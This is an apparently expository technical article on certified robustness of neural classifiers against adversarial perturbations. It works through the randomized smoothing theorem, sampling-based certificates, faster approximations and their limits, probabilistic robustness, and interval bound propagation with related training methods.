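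To check that H really is the worst case, compare it with K. Wherever K extends beyond H, the ratio is above t. Wherever H extends beyond K, the ratio is at most t. Writing old(·) and new(·) for a region's share of each cloud,

new(K) − new(H) = new(K outside H) − new(H outside K)
≥ t [old(K outside H) − old(H outside K)]
= t [old(K) − old(H)] ≥ 0.

So K contains at least as much of the new cloud as H does. This result is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which statisticians use to find the best test for telling two distributions apart.

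It remains to calculate H's share of the new cloud. Only the component of the noise along δ matters, and it is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the plane must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud a distance ‖δ‖ towards the plane. H's share of the new cloud is therefore

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). In the example with σ = 0.5 and a 99% vote, an attack of length 1 can reduce the majority to 63% at worst, and g's answer does not change.

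With more than two classes, the same argument in reverse shows that the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). This upper bound meets the lower bound on the top class's share when ‖δ‖ equals R.

Levine et al. and Salman et al. later published a more general result, which gives another way to understand the theorem. If p is the share of votes for a class, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ for each unit of distance the image moves. More noise makes the vote change more slowly, so a given majority certifies a larger radius.

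### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues call their bound tight because nobody can certify a larger radius from pA, pB and σ alone. For any perturbation δ longer than R, some base classifier has exactly these vote shares at x but makes g predict a different class at x + δ. The half-space in the proof is such a classifier when there are two classes.

A particular network need not have an adversarial example just outside the radius. There is one if f is a linear classifier with two classes, because smoothing then leaves its answers unchanged and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

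For other classifiers, the true radius can be much larger than R. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the input is a single number and σ = 1. Suppose f outputs −1 within 0.613 of zero and +1 everywhere else. At zero, 54% of the noisy copies fall outside this interval, so g outputs +1. At any other input, the share is even larger, so g outputs +1 everywhere and no perturbation can change its output. But the theorem certifies a radius of only 0.1 at zero, because it uses the 54% vote but not the shape of f.

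The example also shows that f and g can differ, since f outputs −1 at zero while g outputs +1. A certificate for g therefore guarantees nothing about f's output when run once on a clean image.

### From votes to a certified radius

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure for one image is:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as a guess at the top class.
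2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the class's true share of the vote, using a standard method for proportions (the Clopper–Pearson interval) with an error rate of 0.001.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because the confidence bound is valid only for a class chosen before the count. The class that wins a count probably got some of its votes by luck, so using the same votes to choose the winner and measure its share would overstate that share. If step 1 picks the wrong class, the procedure usually just abstains.

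The table shows what this procedure gives for σ = 0.5:

| Votes for the chosen class, out of 100,000 | Lower bound on its share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50,400 | 49.9% | abstain |
| 60,000 | 59.5% | 0.12 |
| 90,000 | 89.7% | 0.63 |
| 99,000 | 98.9% | 1.14 |
| 99,900 | 99.87% | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |

Sampling uncertainty reduces the radius only from 1.16 to 1.14 when 99,000 of 100,000 votes agree, but it is the only limit on the radius when the vote is unanimous. If the true share were 100%, the theorem would give an infinite radius, but no finite sample can establish that. After n unanimous votes, the lower bound on the true share is 0.001^(1/n), which approaches 1 slowly. At σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is 1.23 with 1,000 votes, 1.60 with 10,000, 1.91 with 100,000 and 2.17 with a million.

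Cohen and colleagues' formula gives about 218,000 samples to certify a radius of 4σ, although they state that it takes about 100,000. With 100,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified is 3.81σ. To certify larger radii, raising σ usually takes less computation than drawing more samples, but f then has to recognise noisier images.

The procedure also loses some radius by counting all the remaining votes for a single rival class. Suppose that the top class has 60% of the vote and no other class has more than 10%. At σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38, while the simplified one gives 0.13. Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because they found that most of the remaining votes usually go to one class.

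At an error rate of 0.1% per image, a test set of 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues show how to correct for this when reporting certified accuracy. If the measured accuracy is 60% on 10,000 images, their formula gives 99.9% confidence that the true figure is at least 59.8%.

### Answering without certifying

An operator who needs only g's prediction, not a radius, can use far fewer samples. Cohen and colleagues take a vote over noisy copies of the image and abstain if the top two classes are too close to separate statistically. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, using 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image, and the method abstained on 12% of images, mostly ones that g would have misclassified anyway. With 10,000 copies, the abstention rate fell to 1%.

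An attacker may still be able to make the system abstain, which the certificate does not rule out. The theorem is about g, whose answer depends on the exact vote shares. A perturbation slightly shorter than R might reduce the majority to 50.1%. The answer of g would stay the same, but an operator with a few thousand samples couldn't confirm it and would have to abstain, which matters if the system has to act. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the majority keeps some margin.

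### Earlier certificates from noise

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), by Lécuyer and others, introduced a way to derive certificates from noise, called PixelDP, before Cohen and colleagues' work. Differential privacy, which comes from database research, limits how much the distribution of a randomised output can change when one person's record changes. Lécuyer and others treat a small change to an image like a change to a record. They add a layer of noise to the network and average each class's score over repeated runs. They certify the answer if the lower bound on the top class's average score is far enough above the upper bounds on the others.

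Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Gaussian Noise*, obtained larger radii by comparing the two noisy distributions using the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. For σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 99% and 1%, their formula gives a radius of about 0.95, compared with 1.16 from the theorem of Cohen and colleagues. Both radii are valid, but the one from Li, Wang and colleagues is smaller because bounding the divergence discards information that the Neyman–Pearson argument keeps.

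### Why the base classifier has to learn noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but one that classifies noisy images poorly gets a small radius or none. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 28. An ordinary network isn't trained on images this noisy, so there is no reason to expect it to classify them correctly. Cohen and colleagues therefore train f on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ used for certification.

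They justify this choice by starting from the aim that f should vote correctly as often as possible. Training should therefore raise the logarithm of the probability of a correct vote, summed over the training images. A vote is either right or wrong, which gives gradient descent no useful gradient, so they replace it with the probability that the network assigns to the right class. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so the average logarithm over noisy copies is a lower bound on the target. Ordinary noise augmentation maximises exactly this bound.

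Noise augmentation has to achieve less here than when the aim is to protect f itself, because f only has to classify most noisy images correctly. Li and colleagues make the same distinction. They note that training on Gaussian noise had already failed as a defence on its own, and describe the noise added at test time as the key component of their method.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured how much the training matters. Some of their tests use Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise and gives certificates in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. The table shows certified accuracy at radius 0.5, using the certificate of Lécuyer and others for Laplace noise and that of Cohen and colleagues for Gaussian noise:

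| Images | Noise and norm | Ordinary training | Training on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace, ℓ1 | 10.6% | 55.7% |
| ImageNet | Laplace, ℓ1 | 5.4% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian (σ = 0.5), ℓ2 | 0.8% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet | Gaussian (σ = 0.5), ℓ2 | 0.2% | 45.4% |

The 10.6% probably doesn't reflect real robustness. A network that gives the same answer to every very noisy image is extremely stable and right about 10% of the time, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. The figures at larger radii fit this explanation. As the radius rose from 0.5 to 3, certified accuracy fell only from 10.6% to 7.1% without noise training, compared with a fall from 55.7% to 6.4% with it.

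Some training methods work better for smoothing than plain augmentation. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, add a loss term that penalises f when its prediction on one noisy copy of an image differs from its average prediction over several copies. Two copies per image are enough. Other methods run adversarial training on an approximation of g (SmoothAdv) or directly maximise an approximation of the certified radius (MACER). Jeong and Shin report that one of their CIFAR-10 networks was more robust than those from the competing methods and trained 2.7 times as fast. Adding their term to the strongest existing method raised the average certified radius from 0.785 to 0.799, with misclassified images counted as zero.

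### Removing the noise before classification

Someone certifying an existing network may be unable to retrain it, for example because it runs behind a company's online service. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), by Salman and others, puts a second network, trained to remove Gaussian noise, in front of the original. Each noisy copy passes through this denoiser first, so the unchanged classifier receives images close to the clean ones it was trained on.

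The certificate remains valid because the theorem applies to any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. This is true even if the denoiser works poorly. If it leaves artefacts that confuse the classifier, the vote becomes less decisive and the radius shrinks.

*Denoised Smoothing* reports results almost as good as those of Cohen and colleagues when the denoiser was trained with access to the classifier's internals, but noticeably worse results when it was trained only by querying the classifier.

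Later work uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The certifier starts the model at the step whose noise level matches σ, which gives a strong but imperfect denoiser. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that denoising over many steps is slow and lets errors accumulate, so the result can differ substantially from the clean image.

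### Replacing the votes with an approximation

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet one, nearly all of it spent running f on noisy copies. Lin and colleagues try to avoid those runs. They also want to certify ordinary networks with no noise training. Their method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, works as follows:

1. Run the network once on the clean image, and compute how the features just before its last layer respond to small changes in the input.
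2. Assume that the features respond linearly to the noise. Gaussian noise in the input then gives approximately Gaussian class scores, whose mean and covariance follow from a formula. The formula also includes some uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
3. Convert this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. This conversion is the Laplace bridge.
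4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and put a lower confidence bound on that share into σΦ⁻¹(·).

The samples in the last step take little compute because each is only a list of ten or a thousand numbers. Lin and colleagues report that certification time per image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, it fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds for one network, a 494-fold speed-up.

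This method loses the guarantee. The theorem requires a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that f really assigns to the class, but the confidence bound in step 4 covers only the samples from the Dirichlet distribution, not how far that distribution is from the real votes. Lin and colleagues prove that the conversion in step 3 is accurate when the class scores vary little, but their bound has an unspecified constant, does not cover the linear approximation in step 2 and is not used to compute the radius. That approximation assumes small noise, whereas noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 norm of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image.

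Their own results suggest that the approximation fails badly. At radius zero, certified accuracy is just the share of images for which the procedure returns the right class without abstaining. For CIFAR-10 networks without noise training, at σ = 0.5, Lin and colleagues report:

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting real votes | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

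Both rows are supposed to describe the same kind of smoothed classifier. Counting 100,000 real votes would detect almost any majority above 51%, but it found a correct majority for only 8.4% of images. If the two methods used the same network and images, then for at least 77% of the images the approximation produced a correct majority that counting did not find. In that case, the high certified accuracy comes from the approximation rather than from g. Training the network on noise greatly improves real smoothing, but it slightly reduced the accuracy reported for Laplace-bridged smoothing.

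The theorem does not certify the classifier that returns the Dirichlet distribution's top class. It applies to averages of one fixed function over Gaussian noise, whereas the approximation uses a new linear model at each image. There is no proven limit on how quickly the approximation's answer can change between neighbouring images, so the reported radii are best read as estimates.

A 2024 method by Voracek achieves much of the saving without this problem. It still counts real votes but uses more efficient statistics, including confidence bounds that stay valid as the votes come in. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, using noise-trained networks, it took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 40.9%, against 41.4% for the standard procedure. On ImageNet, it took 24.9 seconds instead of 123.5.

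## If sampling misses adversarial perturbations, why is a certificate from samples valid?

Cohen and colleagues certified ImageNet pictures, which have 150,528 coordinates, using 100,000 samples each, the same number they used for CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.25, their smoothed ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. These results are at odds with Sutton and colleagues' argument that certifying robustness with random noise requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension n, because that many are needed "to find even one which changes the classification".

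A certificate based on 100,000 samples is valid even though those samples can easily miss an adversarial perturbation, because it doesn't depend on finding one.

### The methods that Sutton and colleagues cite

Sutton and colleagues give three examples of the algorithms they have in mind. One is the voting procedure of Cohen and colleagues.

The Rényi-divergence method of Li and colleagues also counts answers on noisy copies, but its proof is based on how much the distribution of answers has to change before a different class can win. The winner is safe as long as an attack of length L can only change the distribution by less than that. For Gaussian noise, the most such an attack can change it is αL²/2σ², where α is the order of the divergence. Li and colleagues consider Gaussian noise a good starting point because networks can learn to withstand it much more easily than they can learn to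 withstand attacks.

The third example concerns text. In 2023, Ye, Yin and colleagues, in *UniT*, certified classifiers against attackers who replace words with synonyms. If a text has 20 words and each has five possible forms, there are about 95 trillion versions, far too many to check. Their method can work in two ways:

- It can average the classifier's scores over randomly chosen synonyms. A certificate then requires the top class to lead by more than a margin calculated from the synonym sets.
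- It can add Gaussian noise to the lists of 768 numbers that the language model BERT uses to represent each word, and apply the radius formula of Cohen and colleagues. Ye and colleagues calculate the furthest that each word's synonyms can move its list, then take the square root of the sum of the squares. If the certified radius is at least this large, no combination of synonyms can change the vote.

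All of these methods estimate how strongly the base classifier favours one answer under random changes, and none of them needs to observe an error. If all 100,000 samples get the same answer, the certifier obtains the largest radius possible with that many samples, even though a tester looking for weaknesses would consider the search a failure.

### What the samples cannot miss

Estimating a vote share is like running an opinion poll, where the sample size needed hardly depends on the country's population. If 90% of noisy copies get the same answer, the standard error after 100,000 draws is about 0.1 percentage points, whether the image has 3,072 coordinates or 150,528.

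An error region could be too small for the samples to hit, but it would then also be too small to change the vote anywhere nearby. If an attack of length d changes the answer of the smoothed classifier g, the base classifier f must give the original answer on at most half of the noisy copies of the attacked image. These copies overlap with those of the clean image, so the smoothing theorem implies that f also misclassifies at least a fraction Φ(−d/σ) of the clean image's noisy copies.

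With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 draws around the clean image, this gives:

| Length of an attack that changes the vote | Errors among the clean image's noisy copies, at least | Expected number in 100,000 draws | Chance of seeing none, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.3% | 2,275 | practically zero |
| 0.75 | 0.13% | 135 | practically zero |
| 0.95 | 0.007% | 7 | 0.07% |
| 1.25 | 0.00003% | 0.03 | 97% |

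A unanimous vote therefore rules out any successful attack on g up to a length of about 0.95, with an error rate of one in a thousand. An attack of length 1.25 could go undetected, so the procedure doesn't certify that far. This calculation doesn't depend on the dimension.

The number of classes can slightly affect the certified radius. One confidence bound is enough if all the remaining votes are counted for a single rival. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to bound each class separately, which can give a larger radius but means that any of several bounds might fail. With 1,000 classes, the standard correction for this divides the permitted error rate by 1,000, which lowers the largest radius after 100,000 unanimous votes from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

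Delattre and colleagues reduce this loss by grouping unlikely classes together. They also report that work by Voráček in 2023 and 2024 divided the error rate incorrectly when it used several bounds, a mistake that can invalidate a certificate. They give a counterexample to dividing the rate by two regardless of the number of classes.

### An attack on f that does not affect g

The earlier ball of errors shows how f can be vulnerable even though g has a valid certificate. The ball has a radius of 0.05, and its edge is 0.05 from a clean CIFAR-10 image. Suppose f is right everywhere outside it. Noise with σ = 0.25 lands in the ball with probability below 10⁻⁶⁸⁰⁰, so all 100,000 votes agree in practice, and g receives a certified radius of 0.95. An attacker can still make f misclassify the image by moving it just over 0.05 in the right direction.

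If the attacker submits the same altered image to g, the attack fails. The smoothed classifier adds fresh noise with a typical length of 13.9, which carries practically every copy out of the ball, even if the altered image is at the ball's centre. No perturbation of any length can change g's answer in this example, so only the number of samples limits the certificate to 0.95.

An operator who relies on the certificate therefore has to deploy the vote as well. An operator who certified g but ran f once on each image to save computation would still be open to this attack. Cohen and colleagues draw the same distinction between their method and earlier work, which treated a network's robustness to noise as a sign that the network would also resist attacks. Smoothing instead uses that robustness to build a new classifier.

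A certifier needs to know how f behaves between the sampled points to rule out small pockets of error in f itself. One way is to prove a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the network's scores can change as the input moves. If the top class leads by a wide margin and the scores can change only slowly, no nearby input can have a different answer. But Delattre and colleagues note that computing the exact constant is intractable in general, and that the available bounds often take a lot of computation or are very loose. Their own method uses assumptions about this constant to certify larger radii for g, whereas the theorem of Cohen and colleagues needs no such assumptions.

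### When the exponential cost returns

Certifying a radius r at an error rate of one in a thousand takes about 6.9/Φ(−r/σ) unanimous votes. That is about 300 votes for r = 2σ and 218,000 for r = 4σ. The number of votes grows exponentially in n only if r/σ grows in proportion to √n, which can realistically happen in two ways.

One way to choose the noise is to keep its total length fixed across dimensions, as Theorem 1 of Sutton and colleagues does. Suppose f has a flat boundary 0.5 from the image and the noise has a typical length of 5. On CIFAR-10, σ is then 0.09, and noise crosses the boundary about once in 67 million draws. A certifier with 100,000 samples would almost certainly get a unanimous vote and certify a radius of 0.34. On ImageNet, noise of the same length would give a radius of only 0.05. Both certificates are valid, because the true radius of g for a flat boundary is also 0.5,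 which is larger than either. Samples that miss the boundary only make the certificate weaker, and certifying the full 0.5 would take exponentially many samples.

The other way is to aim for a fixed limit on the change to each colour value. To cover every change of up to 8/255, a Euclidean certificate needs a radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. With σ = 0.25, certifying those radii would take about four trillion unanimous votes per image on CIFAR-10 and more than 10⁵⁰⁰ on ImageNet.

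A larger σ avoids this problem. With 100,000 unanimous votes, σ = 0.46 would be enough on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet. Noise of 3.2 is over three times the full brightness range of 0 to 1, but Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures can tolerate more noise. For example, averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224-pixel picture gives a 56-pixel picture with a quarter of the noise. The larger picture can therefore take four times the σ, and get four times the certified radius, before it becomes as hard to recognise as the smaller one.

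The base classifier still has to recognise images after noise is added. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the smoothed ImageNet classifier's accuracy on clean images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. In practice, the difficulty of classifying noisy images limits smoothing long before the number of samples becomes impractically large.

Sutton and colleagues' claim therefore holds when noise is used to search for weaknesses of f, but not when it is the basis of a vote, as in the methods they cite. They say in one passage that these algorithms "may" require exponential computation, but they leave out this qualification when they discuss certification. The computation is exponential only when σ is too small for the desired radius.

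### Certificates for the network itself

The samples support a different guarantee for f, called probabilistic robustness. After 100,000 draws without an error, a tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence that at most one noisy copy in about 14,500 changes f's answer for that image. The same confidence bound gives g its radius of 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

This is the right property to certify when the concern is random disturbances. Suppose a camera takes 30 pictures a second of an unchanging scene, and electronic noise disturbs each picture independently. If the noise has the distribution that the tester sampled, a failure rate of one in 14,500 would mean an error about every eight minutes. That may be acceptable for some uses, but a safety-critical system would need a much lower rate.

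Very low failure rates are expensive to measure by plain sampling. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Stefan Webb and others break a rare failure into a series of more common events, a technique called multi-level splitting:

1. Define a score s that is negative when the network is right and zero or more when it is wrong, such as the highest score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one.
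2. Draw random perturbations, and choose a level that a reasonable share of them exceed.
3. Use the perturbations above that level as starting points for drawing more perturbations above it, and find what share of these exceed a higher level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares together.

For example, a failure rate of one in a million is the product of six shares of one in ten. Measuring that rate directly with a typical error of 10% would take about 100 million draws. Splitting would take about 5,400 draws at each of six levels, or 32,400 in total, if the draws were independent. In practice, each new perturbation depends on the one it started from, so splitting needs more runs of the network than this.

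Cohen and colleagues considered this technique for estimating vote shares but did not use it, because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees. It is therefore better described as an efficient estimate than as a certificate. Plain sampling takes more computation but gives a proven confidence bound.

Probabilistic robustness can also be easier to learn. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows that for some classes of problem, if any nonzero share of harmful perturbations is permitted, however small, a learner needs no more training examples than for ordinary classification. If the permitted share is zero, the number of examples needed can be arbitrarily large.

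Interest in probabilistic robustness has grown, but *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the subject, notes that most robustness research still concerns the worst case. Zhang and colleagues have since published a benchmark, *PRBench*, and a training method, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*.

But even an exact estimate of the failure rate doesn't protect against an attacker. In the ball-of-errors example, a certificate that f almost never fails under noise would be correct, but the attack of length 0.05 still works because the attacker chooses the perturbation instead of drawing it from the tester's distribution.

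*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of the risk for cases where the distribution of perturbations is unknown. How informative the estimate is about the risk from an attacker depends on which distributions it covers. An attacker can still use a perturbation that is rare under all of them if it covers only spread-out distributions. If it also covers distributions that put all their weight on a single perturbation, a guarantee of no failures has to hold for every perturbation separately, which is the same as requiring worst-case robustness.

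## How does interval bound propagation certify without sampling?

A guarantee for the network itself has to cover every allowed perturbation, including those a random sample would miss. Interval bound propagation (IBP) covers them all by computing, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each activation, so it doesn't need random draws or a vote.

The computed ranges are usually wider than the true ones, and on an ordinary network they are too wide to certify anything. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that suitable training removes most of the excess width but greatly reduces clean accuracy.

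### From a box of inputs to a certificate

If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, the allowed inputs fill a box, which is what a ball in the ℓ∞ norm looks like. IBP describes a box by its centre c and its half-width r:

1. At the input, c is the clean image and r is ε in every coordinate.
2. A linear layer, which computes Wz + b from its input z, moves the centre to Wc + b and changes the half-width to |W|r, where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value.
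3. An activation function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, never falls as its input rises. Applying it to both ends of each range therefore gives the new range.
4. After the last layer, the certifier takes the lowest possible score of the right class and subtracts the highest possible score of each other class. If all these worst-case margins are positive, the image has a certificate.

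Step 2 uses absolute values because, in the worst case, each coordinate moves in whichever direction does more harm, so a weight of −2 matters as much as a weight of 2.

Each box contains every output its layer can produce from the previous box, so the last box contains every score that an allowed input can produce. It may also contain scores that no allowed input can produce, which makes the bound loose but still valid. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

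Gowal and colleagues tighten step 4 by merging the subtraction of class scores into the last linear layer. Suppose a hidden unit h lies between 0 and 5, the right class scores h + 1, and the wrong class scores h. Bounding the two scores separately gives a worst-case margin of 1 − 5 = −4. Subtracting first gives a margin of (h + 1) − h = 1 for every h.

### An example where the bound fails

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one score, which is positive when the network gives the right answer. The hidden units are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the score is their sum minus 0.9. The input is (0.6, 0.2) and ε is 0.1.

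| Quantity | Clean value | Range from IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Score | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

IBP's lower bound on the score is 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.1, so it cannot certify the input. But the true minimum is 0.1, so no attack can succeed. The ranges of the two hidden units are exact, and the error comes from adding them as if the units varied independently. Their minimums cannot occur together, because the first unit reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.3 and the second reaches 0.6 only when x₂ is 0.1. Both units stay positive throughout the box, so x₂ cancels and the score is 2x₁ − 0.9.

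IBP can certify this input against smaller perturbations. Its lower bound is 0.3 − 4ε, which stays positive up to an ε of 0.075. The true minimum is 0.3 − 2ε, so the true robustness radius is 0.15, twice what IBP certifies.

### Why ordinary networks have such wide ranges

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures this problem with a ratio called tightness, the width of the true range divided by the width of IBP's range. For two linear layers with no activation function between them, the true half-width of the output is |W₂W₁|ε and IBP's is |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, so contributions with opposite signs never cancel. In the example, the tightness is 0.2/0.4, or one half.

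Larger networks have more opportunities for cancellation. If d hidden units with random weights connect an input coordinate to an output, their contributions have random signs and their sum is of order √d. IBP adds the absolute values of the contributions, which gives a sum of order d. The tightness is therefore about 1.25/√d, or 0.056 for 500 hidden units, so IBP's range is about 18 times too wide. The excess multiplies with depth. For six random linear layers of width 500, the theorem of Mao and colleagues puts the tightness below 0.0002.

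Training does not remove the problem unless it is designed to. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 for a network adversarially trained with changes of up to 2/255 per colour value. They used very small boxes because the true range of a ReLU network is too hard to compute for larger ones.

A stronger verifier can sometimes succeed where IBP fails. One such method, branch and bound, splits the problem into cases according to whether ReLU units are on or off, and bounds each case separately. With enough time it gives an exact answer, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) tried such a verifier on adversarially trained networks. It certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, even though one of the CIFAR-10 networks withstood a strong attack at 2/255 on 72.4% of test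 images. Many of those images may be safe, but the verifier could not prove it for any it tried in the time allowed.

Gowal and colleagues give an example of why the proof matters. Their network seemed robust on an image of a handwritten eight, because an attack with 200 gradient steps and ten random restarts found no allowed change that caused an error. But an exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the image as a two.

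### Training on the bound

Gowal and colleagues make the bound part of the training loss. For each training image they form a list of worst-case scores, with the right class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. The loss is then

κ × (loss on the clean scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores).

They start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then slowly lower κ to one half and raise ε to its target. Their tests showed that the gradual increase in ε was necessary. Training takes relatively little computation because the bounds are simple. On a small network for handwritten digits, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with adversarial training.

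The worst-case scores depend on the weights, so gradient descent can reduce the loss by making the ranges narrower. Gowal and colleagues checked how well this worked by comparing IBP's results with those of a slower, more exact solver on the same trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP failed to certify a correct answer for 68.44% of test images, and the solver failed for 67.96%. The gap was larger at 2/255, where IBP failed for 55.88% and the solver for 49.98%.

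A network can narrow its ranges by avoiding cancellation. In the example, a single hidden unit, ReLU(2x₁), minus 0.9 gives the same score as the original network everywhere in the box, and IBP's range for it is exactly 0.1 to 0.5. The two networks differ outside the box when x₂ is larger than x₁, because the original score then depends on both inputs and the replacement's depends only on x₁.

Mao and colleagues prove that this restriction is severe for two linear layers. IBP is exact for every input box only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them through the hidden units contribute with the same sign. If none of the weights is zero, a network with d inputs and d outputs then has only 2d − 1 free signs among the d² in its overall weight matrix. For d = 100, that is 199 out of 10,000. Real networks don't have to satisfy the condition exactly, but training at large ε pushes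 them close to it, and tightness reached 0.98 in one of the paper's experiments.

A network can also narrow its ranges by switching units off. If a ReLU unit's entire input range is below zero, the unit outputs exactly zero and adds no width to the ranges in later layers, but it also passes on no information.

These restrictions explain much of the loss of clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Gowal and colleagues, the error rate on clean images was 16.66% with ordinary training, 29.84% with IBP training at 2/255 and 50.51% with IBP training at 8/255. Making the network wider recovers some accuracy because it gives the network more ways to fit the data while keeping ranges narrow. Mao and colleagues found that making it deeper was less useful. Accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell.

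### How the interval loss differs from noise augmentation

Noise augmentation trains on an average loss and adversarial training on the worst loss that an attack finds, but IBP trains on an upper bound for the loss at every allowed perturbation. All three are easy to calculate for the example, using the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−s)) for a score s:

| Loss | Score used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.3 | 0.554 |
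| Average over uniform noise in the box | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.556 |
| Worst allowed perturbation | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| IBP | −0.1 | 0.744 |

Noise barely changes the loss, as with the linear classifier earlier. The IBP loss overestimates the worst-case loss and can never underestimate it, so any image with an IBP loss below log 2 (about 0.693) has a positive lower bound on its score and is therefore certified. The noise loss has no such threshold because it is an average, which can be small even if a rare perturbation causes an error.

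*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) makes the same distinction between stochastic and robust optimisation. It notes that the robust approach is usually more conservative, which is consistent with the loss of accuracy under IBP training.

### Reducing the pressure on the network

Huan Zhang and others introduced CROWN-IBP in 2020 to train with more accurate bounds. It uses IBP for the hidden layers but computes the final bound as a linear function of the inputs, so opposite contributions can cancel. To do this, it encloses the output of any ReLU unit whose range crosses zero between two straight lines. Other units are already linear and need no approximation. In the example both units stay on, so the method recovers 2x₁ − 0.9 and its true minimum of 0.1.

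Tighter bounds have not generally produced better networks, however. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) notes that IBP, whose bounds are among the loosest, consistently gave better results than training with tighter bounds. It cites an explanation by Jovanović and others, who found that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise. Most later methods have therefore kept IBP but applied it to less of the problem.

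Müller and colleagues' method, SABR, applies IBP to a smaller box. An attack first looks for the point in the full box where the loss is highest. SABR then places a box of half-width λε around that point, shifts it if necessary to keep it inside the full box, and runs IBP on it. With λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches zero it becomes adversarial training. In the example with λ = 0.1, the small box has its centre at (0.51, 0.2) and a half-width of 0.01. IBP's lower bound on the score there is 0.08, much closer to the true minimum of 0.1 than the −0.1 for the full box.

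Other methods blend the two kinds of training directly:

- TAPS runs IBP through the first part of the network and an attack through the rest. IBP overestimates the worst loss and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel.
- STAPS does the same with SABR's small boxes.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss.

These training losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss. For instance, SABR's small box leaves out most of the allowed perturbations, and the attack may have put it in the wrong place. The certificates are still valid because a verifier checks the finished network over the full box. That verifier usually has to be stronger than IBP, since the ranges are less tight.

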